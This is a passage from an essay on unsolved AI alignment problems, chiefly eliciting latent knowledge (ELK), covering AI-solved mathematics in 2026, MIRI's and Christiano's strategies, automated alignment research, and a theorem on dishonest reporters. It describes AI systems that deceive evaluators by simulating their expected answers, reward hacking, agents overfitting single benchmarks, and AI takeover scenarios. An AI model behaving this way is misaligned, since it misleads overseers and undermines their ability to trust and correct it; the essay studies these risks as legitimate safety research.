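The second reason also makes the search stronger, because engineers who try to schedule flights or lay out circuits meet problems equivalent to SAT, and their failures count even if they have never heard of P versus NP. The note contrasts this with 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Theorists widely believed that no method for 3SUM takes fundamentally fewer than *n*² steps for *n* numbers, but only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to it, and no theorem tied it to a whole class. The author believed the conjecture anyway. When publishing the note in November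 2026, two years after writing it, the author said it was dated, "but that's the point".

ELK has a little of this wider support. A general solution to ELK would also solve ontology identification, so earlier failures on that problem count as failed attempts to solve ELK too. But there are few such problems, and the people who worked on them mostly knew one another's ideas.

Some problems are listed as open only because nobody has checked whether they have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some of the solutions were years old and nobody had updated the list. An alignment problem on a list of open problems may likewise be hard, neglected, or already solved under another name.

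### Open problems in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics used to provide the safest examples of problems that could be judged hard because many able people had failed to solve them. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI systems. That was more than had been solved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier average was under one a year and the most in any year was four, so anyone extrapolating from the past would have expected perhaps one solution in those six months.

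Experts' sense of what was possible was also a poor guide. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof that none lies within an eighth of either edge. Tim Santens, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

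The October release also allows a rough estimate of *s*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and that the model produced results on 372 of them, or 9%, compared with a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. If all 4,000 problems had a solution within reach, *s* was about 9%, and a failure should lower a starting estimate of 50% that a problem has such a solution only to 48%. If only half did, *s* was about 19%, close to the weak search in the table. The model's failure on the other 3,600 or so problems is therefore weak evidence that they are hard, especially as each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing.

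People had built much more on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, cleverer methods may take fewer steps, but they all need at least 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Many other claims of difficulty followed from ETH. For example, it implies that the number of steps needed to find *k* mutual acquaintances among *n* people grows like *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, whatever method is used.

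In late October OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's bound. Apart from less important factors, the number of steps is 2 raised to a constant multiple of

*n* · (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can work. Theorems of the form "if ETH is true, this task is hard" remain valid, but they no longer show that any task is hard. The theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) presented another a month later. Since people simplified the refutation so quickly, it was probably within human reach, but they had searched for 27 years without finding it.

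However, the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the programs people already use for SAT. So ETH was false as a statement about the limit, but it did not mislead anyone who used it to forecast what computers could do with real formulas.

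Ten years earlier Fortnow had defended relying on such assumptions. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he named several, including the strong form of ETH and the unique games conjecture, which implies that certain approximations are infeasible. He could not be sure that they were true, but he thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon, and so they "do point to the extreme hardness" of the tasks in question. These two assumptions had much the same standing, but the strong form of ETH was disproved along with the ordinary one, while OpenAI's model proved the unique games conjecture in the October release.

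Fortnow has since given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), he noted that none of the October results had brought P versus NP closer to a solution. Most of the top 100 problems were also still open in December.

The search changed in 2026 mainly by becoming stronger. A long record of human failure had been reasonable evidence about what humans would do in the next few years, but much weaker evidence about what a new kind of searcher would do. ELK's record of failure is shorter than those of most of these problems, so it is even weaker evidence. The comparison can't show that ELK is easy, however, because nobody can recognise a correct solution to ELK the way we can recognise a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

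### MIRI's turn to policy

After about two decades of work on alignment, MIRI decided that technical research was unlikely to succeed in time. In its January 2024 strategy update, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, a change it had begun in 2023. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it made this change because it had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

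This inference from unsolved problems to a strategy is less direct than it looks. MIRI argued from the field's overall rate of progress, not from any one problem. Its own clearest failure was the more engineering-heavy set of research directions it turned to in 2017, not its work on questions such as ontological crises. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

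MIRI also thought that most of the field was either not working on the core difficulties or assuming them away. If so, few people had seriously searched for a solution, and their failure is weak evidence about whether one is within reach. MIRI's conclusion could still hold, because it depends mostly on time. Most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. A field that has hardly started on the right problems could run out of time even if those problems are not exceptionally hard.

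Other things also influenced the decision. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, which made the remaining time seem shorter. The public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and at a forum in the US Senate the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Money doesn't seem to have been the motive, since MIRI had about two years of reserves and didn't know whether the funders of its alignment research would pay for policy work.

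MIRI still rated its policy efforts as very unlikely to save humanity, but chose them because "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". That is a sound reason for choosing between long shots, but a modest error in either of the two small probabilities being compared could reverse the decision. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research. This person wanted more technical work that could support regulators, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading AI companies and academics than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

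MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* gives a further reason to doubt that more effort would help. It rejects a well-funded crash programme to solve alignment on the grounds that nobody running it could tell which solutions were adequate. This objection would apply even if good answers were easy to produce, and it is strongest for problems that nobody has posed well. If informed outsiders could agree on whether a proposed solution worked, a crash programme would have something to aim at. The objection is therefore partly an argument for stating problems better, although MIRI presents it as an argument for delay.

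### Christiano's return to theory

In 2026 Christiano made nearly the opposite choice, giving up most of his work advising governments and AI developers so that he could lead ARC's theoretical research. In *Returning to ARC*, he begins with the methods that most alignment researchers now work on, which try to shape what models learn from training, monitor and restrain models so that misbehaviour doesn't succeed, or detect misalignment. He put the chance at 20–30% that, before AI became broadly superhuman, people would no longer be able to use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

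Alignment methods that rely on adjusting the details of training would probably fail together, because they would all stop working if very capable models tend to learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of those details. Spreading money across many such methods therefore gives less protection than the number of projects suggests, just as 197 similar proposals cover less ground than 197 independent ones. For this reason, Christiano wanted a backup plan that could succeed where the others fail. ARC's plan is to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does, and use the explanation to predict and correct its behaviour.

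He thought that waiting until the usual methods fail would leave too little time. A delay would probably give people months or years, not decades, and they would be busy with immediate threats. He also doubted that the failure would teach them much. Some models already hack into websites to get a reward, and he thought a model that would try to take over a government might differ from them mainly in ability. If so, researchers already know the problem they would face and can work on it now.

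On top of ARC's roughly 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, Christiano counted some smaller benefits, and estimated that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent. His example was a cut from 20% to 19.6%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or one-fiftieth of the risk. He didn't give all the steps, but one can work backwards. If the whole benefit came from that 10% chance, success would have to remove about a fifth of the risk on average:

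0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

That fifth accounts for the chance that someone would have succeeded later without ARC's current work. It is also an average over all the ways a takeover could happen, including those that existing methods would have prevented if people had used them properly.

Christiano defended the bet, despite its 10% chance of success, by claiming that very few projects of ARC's size could expect to do as well. That claim depends at least as much on his judgments about other projects as on his view of ARC's own problem. He raised one of the main objections himself. He thought it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers would apply them badly, in which case helping developers apply them well might prevent more takeovers than a new theory would. A commenter objected that present systems already don't do what people intend, so it made little sense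 to give current methods a 70–80% chance of continuing to work. Christiano replied with his definition of "break down" and said that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

He also read the history of unsolved problems more hopefully than MIRI did. Mathematicians and physicists have often been surprised by the result of a computation, and in essentially every case somebody eventually explained it. He took this as a reason to expect that neural networks have explanations too. Finding them with reasonable effort is a separate and riskier bet, which he thought was more likely to fail than succeed. The history of science is better evidence that explanations exist than that they can be found with reasonable effort, because people usually study phenomena they have some hope of explaining.

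MIRI and Christiano disagree much more about the alternatives than about whether alignment is unsolved. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments intervene, so cutting the risk by one-fiftieth would make little difference in its view. Christiano puts the overall risk at about 20–30%. He thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by even four years would be very difficult and probably wouldn't happen even after dramatic evidence of danger. MIRI mainly hopes for a much longer halt. Their plans are partly complementary, since MIRI wants to give people time to solve the problem and Christiano asks what they would do with that time.

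A precisely stated problem helps a strategist know when to stop, whatever the odds of success. Christiano described ARC's current bet as specific and falsifiable, and thought that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months. Soares, by contrast, measured the failure of MIRI's 2017 programme by how much hope he and Yudkowsky had left. An outsider could not have checked whether their judgment was right, though it may well have been.

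### The bet on automated research

A third strategy is to rely on AI systems to do much of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment on ten alignment failures, conducted in Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the best evidence that this can work for problems whose solutions can be scored. They gave each failure to five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, which worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score before trying again. The agents shared their results, so each could improve on the others' methods.

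For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model rises from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, the share is 0.3 / 0.6, or a half. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using the geometric mean. This is zero if any of the shares is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another. They rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable, and kept a further benchmark hidden. On all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

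The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't see their results and try again, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 attempts. The researchers who ran the study didn't treat it as a direct contest. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This result matters more for strategy, because it suggests that human ideas about what to try may not be the scarce resource for failures of this kind.

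Models have done less well at judging research without a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, although models had become much better at mathematics in the meantime.

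Experts' labels are an imperfect standard, as the human figure of 77% suggests, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. But nobody could tell when without another way to judge the proposals. If the ability to judge research doesn't improve along with the ability to produce it, AI systems will generate far more proposals than anyone can sensibly accept or reject.

### Which problem statements become more valuable

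Suppose an expert costs $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. A proposal that takes eight hours to write and two hours to judge then costs $1,500, of which $300 is for judging. If an AI system could write one for $12, a hypothetical figure, and a person still had to judge it, the total would fall to $312, about a fifth of the original. If a program could judge it for almost nothing, the total would be about $12, less than a hundredth of the original. Cheap research therefore raises the value of a problem statement most when the statement comes with a cheap way to check answers.

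Research agents will help first with problems that have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues proposed that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. Stating the problem then becomes a larger part of what people contribute. They also have to state it well, because agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that did not generalise. A person who asks agents to reduce deception and supplies one test of it will probably get a model that does well on that test but may still deceive in other situations.

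Mathematical questions benefit for a similar reason, since a computer can check a formal proof. ARC's matrix questions and the conjecture about natural latents, which took people a year to settle, are the sort of problem that AI systems solved in large numbers in 2026. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated that computing for each OpenAI result cost $100 to $1,000, less than ARC's $5,000 prize for either matrix question. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the results had complete formal proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Bloom had faced the same task with Erdős's problems, some of which were so ambiguous that he had to choose the most sensible version.

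ELK benefits less, because an AI system could propose thousands of training strategies, but people would have to look for the flaws in each. The list of known counterexamples would help, since it was enough to sort about 90% of the entries in ARC's contest, and matching a proposal to a known flaw may be easier for a model than judging its overall merit, which is what TASTE tests. Rejecting proposals would then take little work. Accepting one would still require people who understand it, and a system that has learned to produce plausible proposals might get one past them with a flaw that neither the system nor the reviewers had identified.

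MIRI rejects plans to align superintelligence with the help of weaker AIs as unsound. Christiano is more willing to rely on such help, and ARC is hiring someone to automate its research. But he expects conceptual work by AI systems to remain "slop" for some time, optimised to look good in the short term. He thinks they will help least with ambitious projects that people "haven't already systematized". If he is right, the best time to state the hardest problems carefully is before AI systems do most of the work on them.

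## The view that such problems mislead or distract

A carefully stated problem can still send people in the wrong direction, and the more people it attracts, the more harm the mistake does. Most of ELK's critics object to something specific, such as the standard ARC applies to proposals or the kind of AI system it assumes somebody will build. Few think the problem is useless.

### Probability or the worst case

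The contest participant who reviewed the ELK report learned a lot from it but found the worst-case standard strange. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they "reduce the chance of AI x-risk" (existential catastrophe). ARC might then say, for instance, that a training strategy improved the odds of getting the direct translator by about 2%. It might also study cases of medium difficulty.

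The worst-case standard ignores how likely a method is to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A fails if the predictor thinks in concepts very foreign to people (a 30% chance), and method B fails only if the predictor has some rarer feature (a 5% chance). The breaker can defeat both methods, so the builder has to start again. But anyone who had to train a system next month should use B. The reviewer asked what ARC would do if it still had no worst-case solution and believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two years away.

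Christiano and colleagues had given reasons for the standard in the report, though the reviewer did not find them compelling. They feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. For example, a method that relies on people seeing through an AI's tricks could quickly stop working once the AI outsmarts them in important areas, perhaps without clear warning. If so, a success rate measured on today's systems would be weak evidence about the systems that matter. They also thought the worst case might be easier to work on, because researchers can use very simple examples.

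There is a further argument for the standard, but it covers only some of ARC's cases. The SmartVault's planner doesn't choose a plan at random. Suppose that one plan in a million would fool the reporter, and that the planner considers ten million independent plans. The chance that at least one of them would fool the reporter is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%

A plan that fakes the footage can look better than any honest plan, so the planner may well pick it. Even rare failures therefore matter, and a reporter has to be reliable on nearly every plan. But nobody is searching through possible predictors for one that defeats the training strategy. Most of ARC's counterexamples describe how a predictor might happen to work, and the reviewer's objection is much stronger for these.

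The reviewer's ranking would still need a list of the ways each method can fail, which the breaker produces, and a probability for each failure, which ARC did not try to estimate. On changing course, Christiano had written in 2021 that there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He concluded that the field should do both kinds of work at once. That is sensible advice for a field, but a theorist can't use it to decide when to stop, and the ELK report set no condition for stopping.

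### Assumptions built into the problem

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more radical objection, though ELK was not his main target. Many researchers divide alignment into outer alignment, which means finding an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the AI to pursue that objective. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) argued that neither part is necessary and that each may be harder than alignment itself.

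Suppose that designers train an AI to care about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds its plans will produce. The AI will look for plans that trick the grader, because it cares about the estimate and not the diamonds. Turner was 95% confident that such plans would exist, because there are so many possible plans and a superintelligent AI would be looking. The designers must then make a grader that nothing can trick, while running an AI that tries to trick it. He would rather not give an AI that motive.

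Turner compared a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws themselves. Turner also pointed out that people don't simply pursue whatever their brains find rewarding. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is acting on values that past rewards helped form, not trying to get more reward. Turner guessed that this evidence from human minds was worth about one bit against the inner/outer division. One bit halves the odds, so someone who started at 50% confidence in the division should go down to 33%.

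Turner had quoted Christiano's description of the two-part plan, and Christiano replied that the objective only has to match what people want closely enough that the AI can't predict where the two differ in the situations it can reach. This is less demanding than an exact match, but a very capable AI might be good at predicting those differences.

Turner's argument also affects what people should conclude from failure. Nobody has found an objective that is safe for a powerful AI to maximise, whether the goal is to satisfy human values, make diamonds or put a copy of a strawberry on a plate. Because these goals differ so much in complexity, Turner suspected that the trouble came from the approach they shared. He quoted Quintin Pope on "few-cruxed problems", in which a handful of false background assumptions block nearly all progress. The effort people spend before finding those assumptions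 is almost no guide to how much they will need afterwards. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, *s* is close to zero if everyone is searching where there is no solution, so their failure is hardly any evidence that the problem is hard.

The SmartVault has the structure that Turner wanted to avoid, because its planner picks plans that score well under a model of human ratings. Christiano and colleagues had considered not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences. They worried that such systems would be very effective and that somebody would deploy them despite the risks. People can accept this claim about incentives without accepting the inner/outer division.

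Turner's approach also raises ELK's central question. He thought the bottleneck in alignment was controlling how an AI generalises from its training. Whether training on easy questions produces the direct translator or the human simulator is a small instance of that problem. Designers who hope they have trained an AI to value diamonds also need some way to tell whether it values pictures of diamonds instead. So even if the vault is a poor model of future AI, the question about the reporter would probably remain.

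Turner anticipated the defense that the inner/outer problem, even if it was unsolvable, could still guide people to good ideas. He answered, "Many things can guide us to good ideas." The same answer applies to any unsolved problem, which deserves much credit only if it is a better guide than whatever people would otherwise have started from.

### The case for experiments

Christiano and colleagues wrote that many machine learning researchers they had spoken to doubted that theoretical alignment work had good feedback or much connection to real risks. They shared many of these concerns and expected many questions in alignment theory to turn out "subtly mis-posed". But they thought their own builder-breaker game gave strong enough feedback, because the players use only ideas they believe they can make precise, and count it as a failure if they try and can't. Still, both players can share a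 mistaken intuition, which an experiment is more likely to reveal.

When Collin Burns, one of the researchers behind contrast-consistent search (CCS), explained the method to alignment researchers, he worried that a lot of theoretical work was "either ungrounded or intractable", and that a lot of empirical work would not carry over to superhuman models. He wanted to study a problem much like ARC's ELK problem without requiring a solution to the worst case. He hoped to use regularities that neural networks happen to have, which a worst-case analysis can't assume.

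Burns knew that CCS might find what a person would say instead of what the model believed. He expected a language model to represent only a few features that behave like truth. It might represent what is true and what people think is true, but representing what Bill Gates thinks would be of little use unless the prompt called for it. Researchers could find all these features and then choose among them. If there were eight, three yes-or-no facts about the right one could be enough to identify it, since 2³ = 8.

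The later experiment in which CCS probes followed Alice's opinion suggests a difficulty for this plan. Real prompts are full of people's opinions, so the list of candidates may be long and may change from one prompt to the next. The algorithm that Wen and colleagues published in 2025 is better evidence for Burns's general approach, because it matched training on human labels on several tasks. But people could provide labels for those tasks, and Burns had said that the field lacked good ways to test whether a method recovers knowledge that people don't have.

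Experimenters have also found ARC's framing useful. The research group EleutherAI, on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem and says it seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment. The ELK report therefore drew people into experiments as well as theory, although some readers dropped its worst-case standard when they began experimenting.

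### Whether ELK leaves out the hard part

Nate Soares thought that ELK's proponents were overlooking the most dangerous moment in AI development. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities begin to generalise to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he reviewed a series of research plans and asked whether each one dealt with this moment.

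For ELK, Soares imagined a proponent who trains a reporter alongside a developing AI. The reporter reveals when the AI starts to contemplate deception, and further training removes the tendency. Soares expected two difficulties. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as people's technological knowledge built up in their culture and not in their genes, so further training might not correct the AI quickly enough. Second, the AI's concepts might change too fast for the reporter to keep up. He compared this to scanning mammals' brains as they evolved. A researcher might understand the visual cortex quite well, then find that the same tools are nearly useless on an animal that has started to do topology.

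If the reporter did keep up, it would need to be very capable itself, and people would have to keep it honest through the same turn. Soares concluded that the plan was "mostly just assuming its way out from under the hard problem". He warned that the proponents he imagined might be cruder than the real ones.

Somebody from ARC replied that Soares's account of ELK was not very accurate. ARC did not expect people to rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. They also said ELK was meant to be one ingredient in a solution to outer alignment, not to address the sharp left turn. This answers the charge that ELK tries to solve the sharp left turn and fails, but it also means that solving ELK would leave that problem open.

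Christiano replied that the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research. He listed several ways an AI's abilities could reach far beyond its training. It might have an accurate causal model of the world, make longer chains of valid deductions, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. For each, ARC asks whether a proposed alignment method would also keep working, and adds any gap to its list of problems. He also disputed the picture of a reporter decoding an alien mind. ARC usually considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. He asked Soares to describe a computation for which this would fail.

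John Wentworth, who had written on the pointers problem, then objected to Christiano's whole way of working. He thought Christiano was assuming that finding a faithful, concrete version of a problem was not the hard part. If it is the hard part, people who work only on concrete versions will reach the real problem very slowly or never. He also thought that people using this method would overlook dangers nobody had imagined.

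Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant that people could give examples of the difficulty and explain how it defeats particular approaches, not that it had to be formal. As a comparison, he imagined a sceptic telling a cryptographer, who is trying to stop attackers from secretly intercepting messages, that the real difficulty is that security is hard. The sceptic may be right, but the cryptographer still has to work on some particular attack. Christiano accepted that ARC's method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail for reasons no concrete story can describe, but he had not yet seen one that persuaded him.

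Christiano's argument is more convincing about what to work on, since people can't do much with a danger that nobody can illustrate. Wentworth's point matters more for deciding how confident to be about safety. Even if builders eventually defeated every counterexample that anyone could describe, dangers nobody had described could remain, especially in systems far more capable than any that exist.

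Soares did not object to posing hard problems without solutions. In the same essay he used the diamond-making AI as a simplified test, and said a solution that survived the left turn would be an enormous advance. He doubted that Wentworth's search for concepts that different minds share would work, but praised it for aiming to identify an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in its ontology. Later in 2022, Vivek Hebbar included the diamond problem, with unlimited computing power allowed, among the exercises for people applying to work with him and Soares. Applicants had to write down every difficulty they noticed and explain why their failed ideas failed. Excellent answers would earn prizes, probably around $5,000. This closely resembled ARC's contest, with the older diamond problem in place of ELK.

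### The cost of attention

ARC's contest took little money or work. It paid $274,000 in prizes, and if each of the 197 proposals took one person a full week, they took less than four years of work in total. The larger possible harm is that people who learned alignment through ELK kept thinking about it in the same way. One critic on LessWrong suspected that ELK was exciting because it let people feel they were making progress while their discussions became ever more intricate. A commenter on Soares's essay feared that the field was creating a class of experts committed to believing that their own work was good and tractable. Winning many small rounds of a game could easily encourage that belief.

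In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), Adam Shimi, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, defended work on ideas that probably won't succeed. He would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but thought the field was making progress. He took the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". The two formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later used to prove Fermat's last theorem. Shimi also mentioned Copernicus, whose astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's.

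Shimi disagreed with ELK's constraints, ARC's statement of the problem and every proposed solution. He still valued the discussion, because ELK led people to try to solve the problem, show that it was impossible or explain what it left out. But he also gave a reason not to put too many people on it, which was that each approach to a hard question eventually yields less new evidence. He therefore wanted researchers with varied ideas, and thought it was a mistake to ask which researcher the field should have ten copies of.

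The builder-breaker method can be seen as a way of producing such mistakes on purpose. In the Alignment Research Center's contest, for example, rewarding varied answers failed, which suggested rewarding useful variation instead. Failed proposals also changed how Christiano and colleagues saw ELK. At first they thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that favours the direct translator. After working through several penalties that failed in the worst case, they thought some of these penalties could handle the simplest version of the problem, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty.

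Shimi chose his historical examples from fields that eventually succeeded. Plenty of people must have made mistakes that looked just as promising and led nowhere. ARC's failed proposals have taught people about ELK, but that knowledge may not be worth much if ELK is the wrong problem.

### Objections to posing unsolved problems at all

Most of these critics would have accepted a different problem or a different standard. Burns kept ELK but dropped the worst-case standard, and Soares preferred the diamond problem. Pope's and Wentworth's arguments apply more widely. If Pope is right about false background assumptions, a clear problem statement can make them harder to notice, because newcomers learn the assumptions along with the problem. If Wentworth is right, researchers who prefer clear problems will neglect problems that nobody can yet state clearly.

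Pope's argument is weaker against a problem whose assumptions are listed. A critic of the SmartVault can point to the planner and say that nobody should build it, but a vague framing is harder to challenge. Turner, for example, complained that researchers used "outer alignment" in several senses, and he still found much of the debate confusing after years in the field. Listing assumptions does not answer Wentworth's argument, and the only reply to it is that some people should work on problems that are not yet clear.

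Evidence can help resolve at least some of these disagreements. Experiments can show whether the failures ARC imagined occur in real AI systems, and ARC's later research can show whether the narrower problems that replaced ELK are worth solving. Hindsight may not settle how much ELK was worth, because nobody knows what the researchers who worked on it would have done otherwise.

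## Whether a worst-case problem tells us about real AI systems

ARC's worst-case standard leaves open whether real training would produce the human simulator. A theorem from June 2026 gives conditions under which the failure is possible. Experiments on language models give some evidence about how likely it is, although most don't test the hardest case.

### The weather reporter

The theorem comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which Friedl and colleagues describe an AI's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Arrows show what directly influences what, and arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides.

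Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with three measurements, *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃, of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone asks a question, *Q*, and the AI gives an answer, *D*. During training, its reward, *U*, is 1 if it states a measurement correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody measures the sunshine, *Y*, but it influences the measurements, so arrows run from *Y* to them, and the AI may be able to guess *Y* from the report. The developers have only the same reports as the AI, so they can't make the reward depend on the sunshine itself, and no arrow runs from *Y* to *U*.

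A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent for anyone who doesn't. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. Two parties can also understand different amounts of the same data. A drone may stream its laser measurements to an operator who can't interpret them, while the drone uses them to judge the shapes of nearby objects. ELK concerns variables that are latent for the person asking, whether or not the AI observes them.

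Friedl and colleagues treat an agent as a function that takes any change in the environment's probabilities and returns a policy, which is a rule for answering. The agent is "robustly capable" if it returns the best possible policy for every such change. Suppose the payoff depends on the actual wind, and the wind gauge jams so that it always shows no wind. A robustly capable weather reporter that learns about the jam will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

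In the formal definition of ELK, the developers start with an agent Γ₀, a set *O* of variables they can observe, and a set *S* of conditions under which they can train. A training strategy consists of a payoff that depends only on *O*, a way of sampling data, and an algorithm that turns Γ₀ into a new agent Γ₁. The strategy solves ELK if Γ₁ can answer questions about the variables in its environment, is robustly capable at what it was trained for, and is honest.

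### Why rewarding the truth is not enough

An honest answer is the one the agent finds most probable, so it can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offsides. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who trusts them will occasionally make an honest mistake. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed, so he ignores them and makes honest mistakes.

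Developers can't see an AI's beliefs, so the natural plan is to reward true answers and hope that this produces honest ones. A first theorem supports this plan under strong conditions. If the agent's information settles the answer with probability 1 and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof relies on an earlier result that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent whose performance approaches the optimum must have a world model that approaches the true one. Once the model's error is small enough, the agent gives the true answer a probability above one half, so the true answer is its best guess.

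Statisticians have proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report their real probabilities. But these rules need the actual outcome, which ELK's developers don't have. The developers also want the AI to stay honest after training, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

The developers therefore need an evaluator, who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on humid days the AI thinks sunshine is 90% likely, but the evaluator concludes 80% of the time that there was no sunshine. The honest answer then earns an average reward of 0.2, while the dishonest one earns 0.8. More generally, a second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be an "evaluation simulator", the formal version of ARC's human simulator.

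Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator misjudges one day in ten at random, the honest answer "sunshine" matches the evaluator's verdict with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the agent still does better by answering honestly. The second theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its payoff, which would be false of an AI whose answers changed what people did next.

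### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training strategy is also indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training conditions, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even though every piece of feedback was correct.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable value of *Y* with the goal of giving whatever value the evaluator will choose. In training the evaluator always chooses the most probable value, so the same policies are optimal for both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in all conditions is therefore also optimal for the first goal in training, and the strategy gives no basis for rejecting it. When the evaluator errs, this agent gives the evaluator's answer even though it knows the better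 one.

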